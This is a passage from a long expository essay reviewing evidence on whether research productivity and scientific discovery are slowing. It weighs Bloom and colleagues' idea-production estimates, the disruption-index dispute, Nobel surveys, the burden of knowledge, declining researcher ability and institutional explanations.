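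In the economy as a whole, total factor productivity roughly tripled over the period. If progress is measured in absolute gains rather than percentages, research productivity therefore fell by a factor of about 14 instead of 41. It also fell for some crops by this measure. Guzey and colleagues object that Bloom and colleagues should not have measured crop yields in percentages, because yields grew by roughly equal amounts each year. But research on some of these crops grew many times over, so if the yearly gain stayed the same, the gain per researcher fell by as large a factor as research grew.

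Guzey and colleagues are right that the paper is inconsistent. In medicine, it switches to measuring progress in equal steps, counting years of life saved, because life expectancy has risen in a roughly straight line. They are also right that if economists choose the measure by which past progress looks steady, a rise in the number of researchers will always appear as a fall in productivity. The cases therefore cannot be compared as if they measured the same thing. But the result is still informative, because if life expectancy rose steadily while medical research multiplied, keeping up the old pace took more research.

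The switch also doesn't cause the decline. When Guzey and colleagues measured medical progress in percentages, research productivity still fell by a factor of 1.9. They found a small rise, by a factor of 1.2, only when they assumed that life expectancy grows with the logarithm of the number of ideas. Under that assumption, each extra year of life takes more ideas than the one before, so extending life still gets harder.

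Their best point is about an article for managers in which Bloom and colleagues wrote that original ideas were getting more expensive to find. The article didn't explain that an "idea" in the economists' work means a fixed percentage improvement, and that the study didn't count original ideas.

### Was constant productivity ever likely?

Scott Alexander accepted the measurements but argued in *Is Science Slowing Down?*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, that we should by default expect constant progress from an exponentially growing number of researchers.

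He worked out what would have happened if progress had kept pace with research effort. The American economy grew by about 2% a year in 1930, and research effort has since risen about 25-fold. If growth had risen in proportion, it would now be about 50% a year, and someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned more than $40 million by 2018. If gains in life expectancy had kept up with the number of medical researchers, people would have stopped dying of old age decades ago. Perhaps ten people founded experimental psychology and made ten discoveries that every textbook still covers, but nobody expects 100,000 psychologists to make 100,000 equally important discoveries.

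Sport has the same pattern. There were two local marathons in 1900 and there are now more than 800, yet records have not been falling any faster.

These examples are a strong argument against the assumption that β is zero, but they are weaker as an explanation of why trends stay so straight, which Alexander says he doesn't understand. The idea production function offers a partial answer. Suppose effort grows by a constant percentage and β is above zero. If technology grows too fast, ideas become harder to find more quickly than the added effort can offset, and growth slows. If it grows too slowly, the added effort more than offsets the difficulty, and growth speeds up. Either way, the growth rate settles at λ/β times the growth rate of effort, so steadily growing effort is enough to produce a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

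This also means that the trend in technology will slow when research effort stops growing exponentially. When Alexander presented his argument at a conference, someone raised the same worry as Price, that the supply of researchers must run out. Alexander replied that people who say a trend can't possibly continue have a bad record, and that AI might soon do research. The first reply is not very convincing, because the trend in technology depends on the trend in effort. The second amounts to a claim that effort might keep growing.

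### Do new fields make up for old ones?

Another objection is that studying single fields misses the progress made when new technologies replace old ones, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Bloom agreed in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. He said that progress in any one area is bound to slow down, and that the real question is whether enough new fields appear to offset the slowdown.

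Only figures for the whole economy can answer that question, so the answer depends heavily on total factor productivity. Guzey and colleagues call it a terrible measure of innovation, and it does have problems. Economists calculate it as the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital, so it includes every error in the other numbers. It rises when workers move from badly run firms to better ones, even if nobody has invented anything, and it largely misses free products such as online encyclopedias.

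These problems can't plausibly explain the result, because for research productivity to have stayed constant, true growth in the 2000s would have had to be 23 times as fast as in the 1930s. A bigger risk is that the economists overstated the growth of effort. Their measure of effort for the whole economy is investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly R&D but also includes software, books, music and films, and spending on films, for example, isn't meant to raise the nation's productivity. But they also left out research done abroad, which American firms use too, and including it would raise the level of effort.

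### Converting money into researchers

Research spending has to be adjusted for rising prices, and the choice of price index can change the result. Suppose a firm's research budget rises from $10 million to $80 million while consumer prices double and researchers' pay quadruples. The firm's research effort has quadrupled if spending is adjusted for consumer prices, but only doubled if it is adjusted for pay. If the firm's inventions tripled over the same period, its research productivity fell by a quarter on the first measure and rose by half on the second.

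Bloom and colleagues adjust research spending for pay. This makes sense if pay rose because skilled people became scarcer, since the same person then costs more. But if pay rose because researchers became more skilled, each one represents more research effort than before, and the adjustment hides part of the increase in effort.

Adjusting for consumer prices instead of skilled workers' pay would usually make the measured fall in research productivity steeper, because that pay has risen faster than prices over the long run. Bloom and colleagues' choice to adjust for pay therefore did not produce the decline. The cost of doing research may have risen faster than the pay of graduates in general, for instance because equipment became more expensive, but it would have had to rise 23 times as much to account for the growth in effort.

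### Harder ideas or more duplication?

Bloom and colleagues' figures, like Lem's, can't be used to separate the effect of ideas getting harder to find from that of researchers duplicating more of each other's work. When growth is steady, the data determine only the ratio λ/β. For chips, the ratio is about 5, which fits λ = 1 and β = 0.2 but also λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1.

Bloom and colleagues tested this by repeating their calculations with λ = 0.75. Research productivity still fell, by 4.1% a year for the whole economy instead of 5.3%, and by 5.1% for chips instead of 6.8%. Of the cases that had shown a fall, only cancer research measured by all papers showed a rise instead, of 0.4% a year.

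Duplication alone cannot explain the result for chips. Effort rose eighteenfold and growth did not speed up, so if β were zero, λ would have to be zero too, meaning the extra researchers contributed nothing. A mixture of duplication and a positive β is quite possible, though. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring these exponents, describes the task as "riddled with difficulties". A single exponent may also combine the effects of harder problems, more for each researcher to learn, and less able recruits as a field expands.

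### Are firms still turning research into inventions?

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) make the most serious recent challenge in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They agree that American R&D has roughly tripled since 1977 while productivity growth has stayed about flat. But they point out that Bloom and colleagues compared research with growth without observing ideas, and assumed that ideas produce growth at a constant rate. If something else held growth back, it would look as though ideas had become harder to find.

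So Fort and colleagues examined separately how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. They matched American patents to confidential census records covering nearly all private employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021.

On the first link, they found no general decline. Patents per dollar of R&D, adjusted for consumer prices, had risen by about half by the 2010s. Adjusting for pay instead would probably make the increase larger. To allow for differences in quality, they also counted citations by other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both measures rose per dollar of R&D, though breakthroughs surged in the middle of the period and then fell back.

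Earlier studies of listed companies had found fewer patents per dollar. Fort and colleagues found the same among listed companies, but those companies' share of patents fell from 63% to 55%, as invention moved towards firms that such studies leave out. (Their own ratio is not quite universal either. It covers only firms in the government's R&D surveys, which held about 60% of the patents.)

They then looked at what happened when an individual firm raised its R&D spending. In the late 1970s, a 10% increase went with about 2.5% more patents, and by the 2010s with nearly 5% more. Returns within a firm still diminish, but less than they used to. Even at the later rate, doubling R&D yields about 40% more patents.

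However, the average number of patents per firm declined over time after allowing for each firm's R&D spending. Fort and colleagues say this gives some support to the view that patents are getting harder to obtain. They ran 18 versions of the test, with different measures of research and patents, and found a clear decline in only two.

The second link, between patents and sales per worker, did not weaken either. From 1977 to 1982, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster than another's had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012 to 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. But the growth in sales per worker that patents don't explain fell for patenting firms in general after the early 1990s.

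*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Goldschlag works, lists possible reasons. New methods may spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest, a slower-growing workforce may produce fewer start-ups, and established firms may use political connections to keep out competitors. An essay in *Asterisk* magazine similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find.

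Patents are an imperfect measure of new ideas. Firms keep many inventions secret, and legal changes since the 1980s have made it easier and more worthwhile to patent inventions, including software. These changes could raise the number of patents per research dollar even if researchers were inventing less. The stable link between patents and growth is some evidence that patents have not become worthless, but the link may also exist because firms that are doing well file more patents.

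The two studies also conflict less than their titles suggest, because they measure productivity differently. Fort and colleagues count patents per dollar, with each patent counting equally, while Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per researcher. If A is the total stock of patents and each researcher produces the same number of patents every year, β is 1, and the stock's percentage growth falls unless the number of researchers grows. A rising number of patents per dollar means that β is below 1, but not necessarily zero. For productivity to be constant by Bloom's measure, the growth rate of the patent stock would have had to triple, as R&D did. Fort and colleagues report that this growth rate rose, with large swings, but not that it tripled.

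They also estimate that patents contributed between 1 and 4 percentage points to patenting firms' sales growth in each five-year period, with no clear upward trend, even though R&D tripled. By these estimates, growth per unit of research fell. Part of the decline comes from their method, which counts a firm's first patent as a huge increase in its stock of patents and each later one as a smaller increase.

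Neither study gives much support to the claim that original ideas are running out. Bloom and colleagues didn't count ideas, and Fort and colleagues found that firms obtain at least as many patents per dollar as they did in the 1970s. The evidence does support a narrower but still important claim, that for most of the past century steady percentage growth in technology has required a rapidly growing research effort. Nothing in the patent data suggests that a constant effort would have been enough.

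## Do papers, patents and prizes show that science is slowing?

Patents and productivity figures measure technology, so they can miss a great scientific discovery, such as the accelerating expansion of the universe. Researchers studying whether science itself is slowing have therefore looked at how papers cite one another and how scientists rank past discoveries.

### The disruption score

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) used a score called the CD index, which runs from −1 to 1. The score is based on the idea that a discovery that replaces earlier work makes that work less worth citing. After Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA, for example, biologists had little reason to cite Linus Pauling's rival triple-helix model.

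To score a paper, one takes every later paper that cites it or any of its references within five years, and sorts them into three groups:

- F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both.
- R is the number that cite its references but not the paper.

The score is (F − B) / (F + B + R). A high score means "disruptive", and a score below zero means "consolidating", because later authors still need the older work.

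If ten later papers fall into these groups as 6, 2 and 2, the score is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. The table adds two cases in which the same paper gets a different score.

| Case | F | B | R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| The database has lost the paper's reference list | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten more papers cite the references | 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.2 |

Watson and Crick's paper scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which also led to a Nobel Prize, scores −0.22 because it built on an existing theorem. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a paper is unimportant. Even a paper that overturned a common assumption can score low. David Baltimore's 1970 paper on an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA scores −0.55, although most biologists had assumed that genetic information flowed only from DNA to RNA.

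Park and colleagues scored 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million American patents from 1976 to 2010 for disruptiveness. They repeated the main analysis on 20 million papers from other databases. The average score for papers fell from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. For drug and medical patents, it fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010. The steepest falls came in the early years.

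A paper scores zero when F and B are equal, and close to zero when R is very large, so a score of zero doesn't mean an absence of disruption. The average can also be zero when many papers are disruptive, as long as consolidating ones balance them. The fall in the average therefore shouldn't be described as a loss of 90% or more of disruption. Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers published each year had stayed nearly constant. The share of such papers fell because the number of other papers grew so much.

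### Missing references

A paper with no references scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because later papers have no references of its to cite. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with this score in the original data. A bug in the charting software left them off the published histograms, but they still counted towards the averages.

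Web of Science, the main database behind the original study, is commercial, and its owners did not allow Park and colleagues to share all of the data. Holst and colleagues therefore looked for the cause in SciSciNet, an open database, where 97% of the papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references. They checked the original documents for 100 such papers and 100 such patents, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. These were missing from the database, as in the second row of the table. Such entries make up a larger share of older records, so the average score falls as record-keeping improves. When Holst and colleagues removed every entry with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

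Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that some important papers really do have no references, such as the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on what physicists now call quantum entanglement. They also found that a fifth of the SciSciNet entries they could check were not research. The critics' sample included millions of editorials and obituaries, and 456 *For Dummies* guides. Web of Science had much better records. It contained 48 of the 100 papers the critics had checked and listed references correctly for 45 of those 48.

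This answers the check of 100 papers well, since that check is weak evidence about Web of Science. It answers the critics' other result less well, because the decline also almost disappeared when they removed papers with a score of 1 from the Web of Science data. But removing those papers is a crude fix, since it discards any truly disruptive ones along with the errors.

Park and colleagues also ran the critics' own statistical model, which treats papers without references separately, on the Web of Science data. The average score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They compare this to the gap between an average paper, at 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, at 0.131. That makes the fall sound enormous, but it could equally mean that the score barely separates Nobel-winning papers from ordinary ones. A fall of 0.082 is also only about a fifth of what they first reported for the physical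 and social sciences. (The model adjusts for other changes too, so missing references may not explain all of the difference.)

The two groups also disagree about a test in which a computer shuffles who cites whom, while each paper keeps its number of references and citations. Shuffled citations carry no information about ideas, so a decline in their scores can't reflect a decline in disruption. Holst and colleagues found that the shuffled scores fell almost exactly as the real ones did. Park and colleagues answered that shuffling leaves R roughly unchanged, so any trend caused by R also appears in the shuffled scores. When they removed R from the score, the real scores fell while the shuffled ones stayed flat. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because after shuffling, hardly any later paper cites both a paper and one of its references. B is therefore close to zero, and this version of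 the score stays near its maximum of 1 in every year.

*Nature* published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026, about three years after the critics submitted their paper. The critique's published title, "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption", is milder than the 2024 one. In a statement from Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where most of the critics work, the project's leader Vincent Ginis still says that "almost the entire decline" disappears, but adds that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, says that the decline remains and is large. According to The Economist, the critics say they have since reconstructed the original Web of Science analysis and that their result holds, while Funk says they did so improperly.

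In *Disruption eruption*, Curry and Waltman (2026) write that the exchange has not settled the matter and that open data would have let others check both sides. The published numbers are easier to reconcile than the press releases. Missing references probably account for much of the originally reported fall, and a much smaller one remains.

### Longer reference lists

The smaller decline could still come from changes in how scientists cite. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. When a paper has a longer reference list, more later papers cite something on the list without citing the paper itself. This raises R and pushes the score towards zero, as in the last row of the table.

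*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) calculates how strong this effect should be. F and B together grow with the number of papers published, while R grows with the number of papers multiplied by the length of their reference lists. Those lists have grown by about 2% a year, which pushes the score towards zero even if nothing about discovery changes. To test this, Petersen and colleagues compared ordinary articles in one journal with its online-only articles, which were longer and had longer reference lists but were otherwise similar.

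Petersen and colleagues analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, leaving out those with fewer than ten references and adjusting for the length of the reference lists. Disruption rose slightly between 2005 and 2015, but the change over the whole period was too small to matter. Park, Leahey and Funk object that the steepest decline came before 1990. This does limit the result, but it also means that the case for a decline depends heavily on the decades with the worst records. Petersen and colleagues still give good reason to doubt that disruption fell much between 1995 and 2015.

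The result for patents has a similar problem. According to Petersen and colleagues, *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023) found that the data lacked many citations at both ends of the period, and that with those restored, disruption had increased in several fields linked to information technology.

In some fields, a high disruption score may not be a good sign. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) summarises work by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors, who argue that in the social sciences a high score usually reflects old ideas under new names, missing citations, or groups of researchers who ignore one another. If they are right, part of the large fall in social science scores could have come from authors crediting earlier work more carefully, which would be an improvement.

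### Evidence from other measures

The original authors' best reply is that many other studies support their conclusion. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which all three of them co-wrote, lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Some use no citations. One analysed the wording of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen by 2010 to about a quarter of its peak. Others looked at car models, Brazilian dance music and Japanese woodblock prints.

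Most of the 105 studies apply some version of the same score to a few overlapping databases, so they can share the same errors and shouldn't be counted as independent confirmations. Measures that don't use citations can have the same problem. In a study of mobile phones, the products that scored as most disruptive at each of four companies were that company's earliest. Early products have few predecessors in the data, so they may score highly for the same reason that a paper without references does.

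In 2023, Park and colleagues also offered evidence from the language of paper titles. Verbs such as "produce" and "determine" became less common and verbs such as "improve" and "enhance" more common, and the number of different words fell as a share of all words. The change in verbs is suggestive, but it could reflect changing fashions in titles. The share of different words is a poor measure because it tends to fall as the number of titles grows, since common words keep recurring.

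Against the overall trend, disruption rose in AI research after 2014 and in surgery on unborn babies, both young or fast-changing fields. Wu and colleagues argue that a data error would not produce this pattern, which supports the view that the score measures something real. But the pattern also suggests that a decline within an established field can be part of an ordinary life cycle. Judging whether science as a whole is slowing would therefore also require knowing how quickly new fields appear.

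### Crowded fields

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects to find out whether fields slow down because they get too big. In subjects where scientists publish many papers a year, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already famous, and the list of most-cited papers hardly changes. The few new papers that join it seldom get there by gradually gaining attention.

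Their explanation starts with scientists' limited time for reading. People in a small field can read most new papers and judge each on its merits, but those in a large field can't, so they judge a new paper by how it relates to work they already know. Authors respond by tying their papers to famous ones, since they would otherwise struggle to get published, read or cited. New ideas also compete for attention. If a few unusual papers appear in a year, readers may discuss one of them long enough for it to catch on, but if hundreds appear at once, each may get too little attention to spread.

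If this is right, hiring more researchers could slow even a field with plenty left to discover. This would be a kind of information barrier, like Lem's, but caused by too many papers rather than too few scientists.

Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) calls the hypothesis plausible, but the citation data don't establish it. Fields usually grow as they age, and Chu and Evans acknowledge that they can't rule out age as the real cause. A small new field may also try many approaches until one works well and attracts more people, in which case the settled canon would cause the growth, not result from it. A stable list of famous papers doesn't necessarily mean stagnation, either. Many of the most-cited papers describe laboratory or statistical methods, which scientists can keep citing as they use them to make new discoveries.

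### Comparing Nobel Prize discoveries

Citation counts reflect what authors put in their reference lists. In 2018 Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen asked scientists directly which discoveries mattered most. Their article in *The Atlantic*, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), describes how physicists, chemists and life scientists compared pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own field and chose the more important one in each pair. A physicist might compare the Compton effect, which won in 1927, with giant magnetoresistance, which won in 2007. Collison and Nielsen then calculated how often discoveries made in each decade would beat those made in other decades.

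The economist Matt Clancy, in *Science is getting harder*, describes results that differ by field:

- **Physics** did best between the 1910s and the 1930s, when physicists developed quantum mechanics, and has broadly declined since.
- **Chemistry** did better in the second half of the twentieth century than in the first, with no clear trend within the second half.
- **Physiology or medicine** followed the same pattern as chemistry.

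The respondents may have preferred older discoveries in physics because those are the ones in the textbooks. Physicists have had since 1932 to recognize the importance of the neutron, much longer than they have had for a discovery from the 1980s. The results for chemistry and medicine count against this as a general explanation.

The survey does not cover discoveries made after 1989. Collison and Nielsen wrote that they stopped there because only three physics discoveries made since 1990 had won a prize, and they considered the shortage itself suggestive. Their count looks too low. By 2018 the committee had honoured Bose–Einstein condensation (achieved in 1995), the accelerating expansion of the universe (1998), neutrino oscillations (1998 to 2001), graphene (2004) and the detection of gravitational waves (2015). Collison and Nielsen may have dated some of these by earlier work, but the shortage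 is smaller than they reported, and later prizes have reduced it further.

Prizes now take longer to arrive. *Science is getting harder* reports that before the 1970s, about 90% went to work published within the previous twenty years, but by 2015 the figure was closer to 50%. This could mean that recent work is less impressive, or that fields make prizeworthy discoveries faster than committees can honour them. If a field makes two such discoveries a year and the committee honours one, the backlog grows by one a year. The average delay would then grow even though the field was doing very well.

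The number of prizes is nearly fixed, so the survey compares only the best few discoveries of each decade and can't show whether the total number of good discoveries rose or fell. But there were far more chemists and biologists in the 1980s than in the 1950s, and if discoveries had remained equally easy to make, the best work of this much larger group would probably have been better. The lack of improvement is some evidence that discoveries had become harder to make, even in the fields that did well.

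### Total discovery and discovery per researcher

Tyler Cowen and the policy researcher Ben Southwood reviewed many such indicators in "Is the Rate of Scientific Progress Slowing Down?" (2019) and concluded that progress had slowed. The indicators that pointed to a slowdown included growth in productivity and national income, gains in crop yields and life expectancy, and progress per researcher. But the numbers of scientists, papers and patents have kept growing.

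Most of the indicators that slowed measure technology or the economy, so the review is stronger evidence of a slowdown in the uses of science than in science itself. Many are also growth rates or ratios, which can fall while the total keeps rising. *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* (Ritter, 2026) uses "slowing" to mean falling research productivity, and stresses that science is still progressing and adding to growth. Ritter notes that growth in American income per person fell from about 2.5% a year between 1948 and 1973 to about 1.4% a year since 2000, although the number of researchers has more than doubled since the early 1970s.

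The information scientist Vincent Larivière calculates that the number of papers per researcher roughly doubled between 1996 and 2023 (cited in Matthews, 2025, *Are groundbreaking science discoveries becoming harder to find?*). The claim that the rate of discovery per researcher is falling is therefore about important results, and it depends on some way of judging importance.

The evidence for that narrower claim is fairly consistent. One study that Wu and colleagues list covers 41 million papers from 1965 to 2020. The share with a disruption score above zero fell from nearly 50% to under 20%, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Because the number of researchers grew, there were fewer such papers per researcher, as Rescher's law predicts. This is only modest support for the law, since the count depends on the disputed score, but the survey results for chemistry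 and medicine after 1950 also fit it.

There is much less evidence that total discovery has fallen. The strongest case is physics, where the evidence is a survey of opinions whose coverage ends in the 1980s. If the yearly number of major discoveries has stayed constant, knowledge is still growing by as much each year as it did two generations ago, though at a much higher cost.

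## Why would research become less productive, and could the decline be reversed?

Whether the decline in research productivity is permanent depends on its cause. Reforms could restore some of the lost productivity if researchers need longer training than they used to, are less able on average, or lose too much time to paperwork, but no reform can replace easy ideas that have already been found.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right | What might help |
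|---|---|---|
| Fishing out | Equally able and well-trained people achieve less in an old field than their predecessors did | New fields and instruments |
| Burden of knowledge | Longer training, narrower experts, larger teams | Faster learning, simpler theories |
| Lower average ability | Output per researcher falls while research takes a growing share of the workforce | Better recruitment and training |
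| Worse institutions | People working under different rules achieve more on the same problems | Reform of funding and careers |

All four can be true at once, and their effects multiply. If problems become twice as hard and the average researcher becomes half as good at solving them, output per researcher falls by three quarters.

### Fishing out

The name "fishing out" comes from comparing research to a lake where the first anglers catch the easy fish and later ones have to work harder for each. Researchers tend to start with the problems that promise the most for the least effort, so the remaining problems are harder on average, as in Chollet's simulation, even if all of them can be solved.

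Old ideas also help people find new ones, as calculus helped physicists. The β in the idea production function measures the net effect of this help and fishing out, and fishing out is the stronger of the two only when β is above 1.

The claim that the easy ideas have been fished out is hard to test because nobody knows how difficult the undiscovered ones are. Economists infer fishing out from falling output per researcher, which is what it is supposed to explain, so the term often just labels whatever part of the decline has no other explanation. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022), an essay on the causes of the slowdown, makes a similar complaint about the metaphor of low-hanging fruit. Falling output may mean that the easy ideas are gone, or that research is now done less effectively.

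The essay adds that people have concluded too early before that gains were running out. The Roman poet Lucretius described an old ploughman who sighed that his work was fruitless and that times had once been better, yet farmers have since got far more out of the land. This is only mildly encouraging because, according to the essay, Europe took more than a thousand years to surpass Roman technology for growing and transporting food.

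Some fishing out is still very likely. Chip makers compete hard, don't depend on academic grants, and have good reason to drop methods that fail. Yet Bloom and colleagues found that chip makers needed 18 times the research effort to keep up the old pace.

### The burden of knowledge

In 2005 the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the recipe model) proposed a different cause, which he called the burden of knowledge. Researchers have to learn earlier work before they can build on it, and each generation has more to learn, so research could become less productive even if good ideas are as plentiful as ever. Researchers can respond by studying for longer, or by learning a narrower subject and working in teams.

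*Scientific stagnation*, a collection of notes on diminishing returns, extensively quotes his evidence on Nobel laureates and the great inventors listed in technological almanacs. He estimates that they typically became active in research at age 23 at the start of the twentieth century and at 31 by its end. The age at which they were most likely to make a great advance rose from about 30 to nearly 40. They did not make up for the later start by staying productive longer.

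A later start could have other causes, such as employers demanding more degrees, so Jones also looked at how broad inventors' expertise was. The average team behind a patent grew by more than 10% a decade, and inventors became much less likely to change technological field between one patent and the next. Demand for degrees alone wouldn't explain why inventors worked in fewer fields afterwards. Longer training and narrower work are what we would expect if each field had become bigger. Longer lives are an unlikely explanation for the later start, because a ten-year-old in 1900 could already expect to live past 60, and few people make great discoveries after that.

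Jones used the world wars, which interrupted many people's studies, to test whether young people can skip training. After the wars, people appear to have made up the lost training before starting research, which they wouldn't have had to do if it were unnecessary. This is good evidence that researchers need training, but it doesn't explain why they need more than they used to, and the wars don't account for the century-long trend.

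The burden's share of the decline is harder to estimate. If a career ends at 60, starting at 31 instead of 23 removes 8 of 37 years, or about a fifth. But a later start mostly reduces the number of people doing research at any time, not what each produces. The growth of teams is a better guide. If a team now achieves what one inventor used to, growth of 10% a decade cuts output per person by a factor of about 1.5 in forty years and 2.6 in a century. Jones estimated that the typical American research worker in 2000 added about a third as much to productivity, in absolute terms, as one in 1900. If teams grew at that rate all century, the burden could explain most of this drop. It would explain much less of the fall in each worker's percentage contribution, which was nineteenfold by his figures.

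The burden of knowledge can also become lighter. Early in the twentieth century, physicists began to finish their doctorates and make great discoveries at younger ages. Jones and Weinberg (2011), also quoted in *Scientific stagnation*, found that the share of physics laureates who did their prizewinning work by age 40 peaked at 78% in 1934 and had dropped to 19% by 2000. Physicists in the early period cited mostly recent papers, probably because quantum mechanics had made much older knowledge unnecessary. In Collison and Nielsen's survey, physicists rated the discoveries of this period highest.

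### Has research run short of talent?

Research may also have expanded so much that it now employs less able people. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) estimate that the average ability of American researchers, meaning how much effective research labour each supplies, fell by 53% between 1960 and 2021, and by 38% between 1970 and 2021. For the period from 1960 to 2017, they estimated a fall of 60% in a May 2024 draft and 49% in a November 2024 draft, so the result depends noticeably on the details of the method.

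They can't observe ability, so they infer it from careers and pay. The figures below come from the November 2024 draft.

1. **Who becomes a researcher.** Researchers rose from 0.6% of the labour force in 1960 to 1.4% in 2017. College graduates rose from about 10% to 37%, while the share of graduates who do research fell. Research therefore grew because many more people went to college, and not because graduates increasingly chose it.
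2. **How widely pay varies.** If colleges first admit the ablest people and then reach further down, ability among graduates becomes more varied, and so does their pay. Pay did become much more varied. Ekerdt and Wu calculate how much weaker the newcomers would have to be to produce the whole increase.
3. **Who changes jobs.** People near the borderline between two jobs are the most likely to switch. Researchers who left research had earned about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that borderline researchers are weaker than average. Graduates who moved into research had earned almost 20% more than those who stayed in other jobs.

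Almost all of the estimated fall in researchers' average ability comes from the expansion of colleges. Research became more selective among graduates, which slightly raised average ability.

Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by graduates' pay, but this doesn't correct for a fall in researchers' average ability. Suppose employers pay $100 for each unit of ability. Ten researchers with one unit each cost $1,000, and later sixty with half a unit each cost $3,000. Dividing each budget by average pay, first $100 and then $50, gives a sixfold increase in effort, but total ability has only tripled.

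These numbers are close to the real ones. The number of American researchers grew about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, while technology improved at a roughly constant rate, so productivity per researcher fell by a factor of about six. If average ability halved, productivity per unit of ability fell by a factor of about three. Ekerdt and Wu therefore describe the remaining decline as half of the published one. A sixfold fall is about 2.6 halvings, and lower ability accounts for one of them.

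If technology grows by 1.5% a year, the correction lowers the estimate of β from 1.72 to 0.93. Fishing out would then no longer outweigh the help from old ideas, and each unit of ability would add about as much to technology, in absolute terms, as it did in 1960. This conclusion depends heavily on the initial estimate of β. Bloom and colleagues, who used spending and a longer period, put β at 3.1 in the published version of their study (3.4 in the working paper). If ability fell at the same yearly rate throughout their period, the correction would lower the published figure only to about 2.4.

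Ekerdt and Wu call the effect transitional because researchers' average ability stops falling once research stops taking a growing share of the workforce. But productivity doesn't recover then, and research effort can grow only as fast as the workforce. With a workforce growing by 1% a year, their model gives long-run growth of about 1.1% a year after correcting for the fall in ability and 0.6% without the correction. Both are below the 1.5% they take as typical of the past.

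The average can also fall without any loss of able people. If ten excellent scientists gain fifty mediocre colleagues, the average drops, but the ten can still do everything they did before unless the newcomers hinder them.

The most doubtful assumption is that ability explains the whole increase in pay differences among graduates. American pay became more unequal for many reasons, and pay differences also grew among workers without degrees. The sensitivities that Ekerdt and Wu report imply that if a tenth of the increase among graduates had another cause, the estimated fall in ability would be roughly 45% instead of 53%. They point out that other forces could also have narrowed pay differences, which would make the estimate too low.

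Evidence that doesn't rely on pay supports the direction of the change, if not its size. In two long surveys of young Americans, begun in 1979 and 1997, those who became scientists and engineers scored lower on an aptitude test in the later group, while other workers showed no similar drop. Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, whose work Ekerdt and Wu cite, found that the average IQ of new doctoral students in Denmark dropped substantially when the country expanded its programmes after 2002.

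Patent citations are harder to interpret. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s collected about 40% fewer citations early in their careers than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year and the technology. The newer inventors may be less able, but the burden of knowledge could also explain the gap if inventors now need longer to become good at their work.

Better training might offset part of the decline in research productivity. Angrist, Diederichs and Ellison (2026), in *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?*, found that graduates of the top eight American doctoral programmes in economics produce 60 to 75% more publications, weighted by impact, than comparable graduates of other American programmes. This evidence comes from one discipline, and some of the gap may reflect differences between students that the comparison missed.

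### Funding, paperwork and incentives

Works in Progress argues that the slowdown is not inevitable, because societies may have become worse at organising research. In the mid-twentieth century, much of the most important work was done in industrial laboratories. Many of those laboratories have since declined, while the teaching staff of American universities has grown from 80,000 in the 1930s to more than 1.5 million.

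Academics advance by publishing in prestigious journals and collecting citations, which they can do with results that are useless or even false. Funders want assurance that a project will deliver, which favours safe proposals. By some estimates, scientists spend nearly half their time applying for grants. Those who win one feel pressure to publish something from the original plan, even if they have found a more promising question.

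The essay cites two pieces of evidence that different arrangements work better. The first comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity that funds people instead of projects, for long periods and with little reporting. Its scientists have done far more innovative work. But the institute also chooses scientists it expects to do exceptional work, so a fair test has to compare them with equally promising people on ordinary grants. Even a careful comparison may miss qualities the selectors noticed.

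The other piece of evidence comes from the unexpected deaths of eminent life scientists. After such a death, the scientist's collaborators published less, but newcomers entered the field, and their work was unusually likely to have a high impact. This evidence is more convincing because nobody chose when the deaths would happen. The field still had good ideas to find, and something about the leading scientist's presence had kept outsiders from pursuing them.

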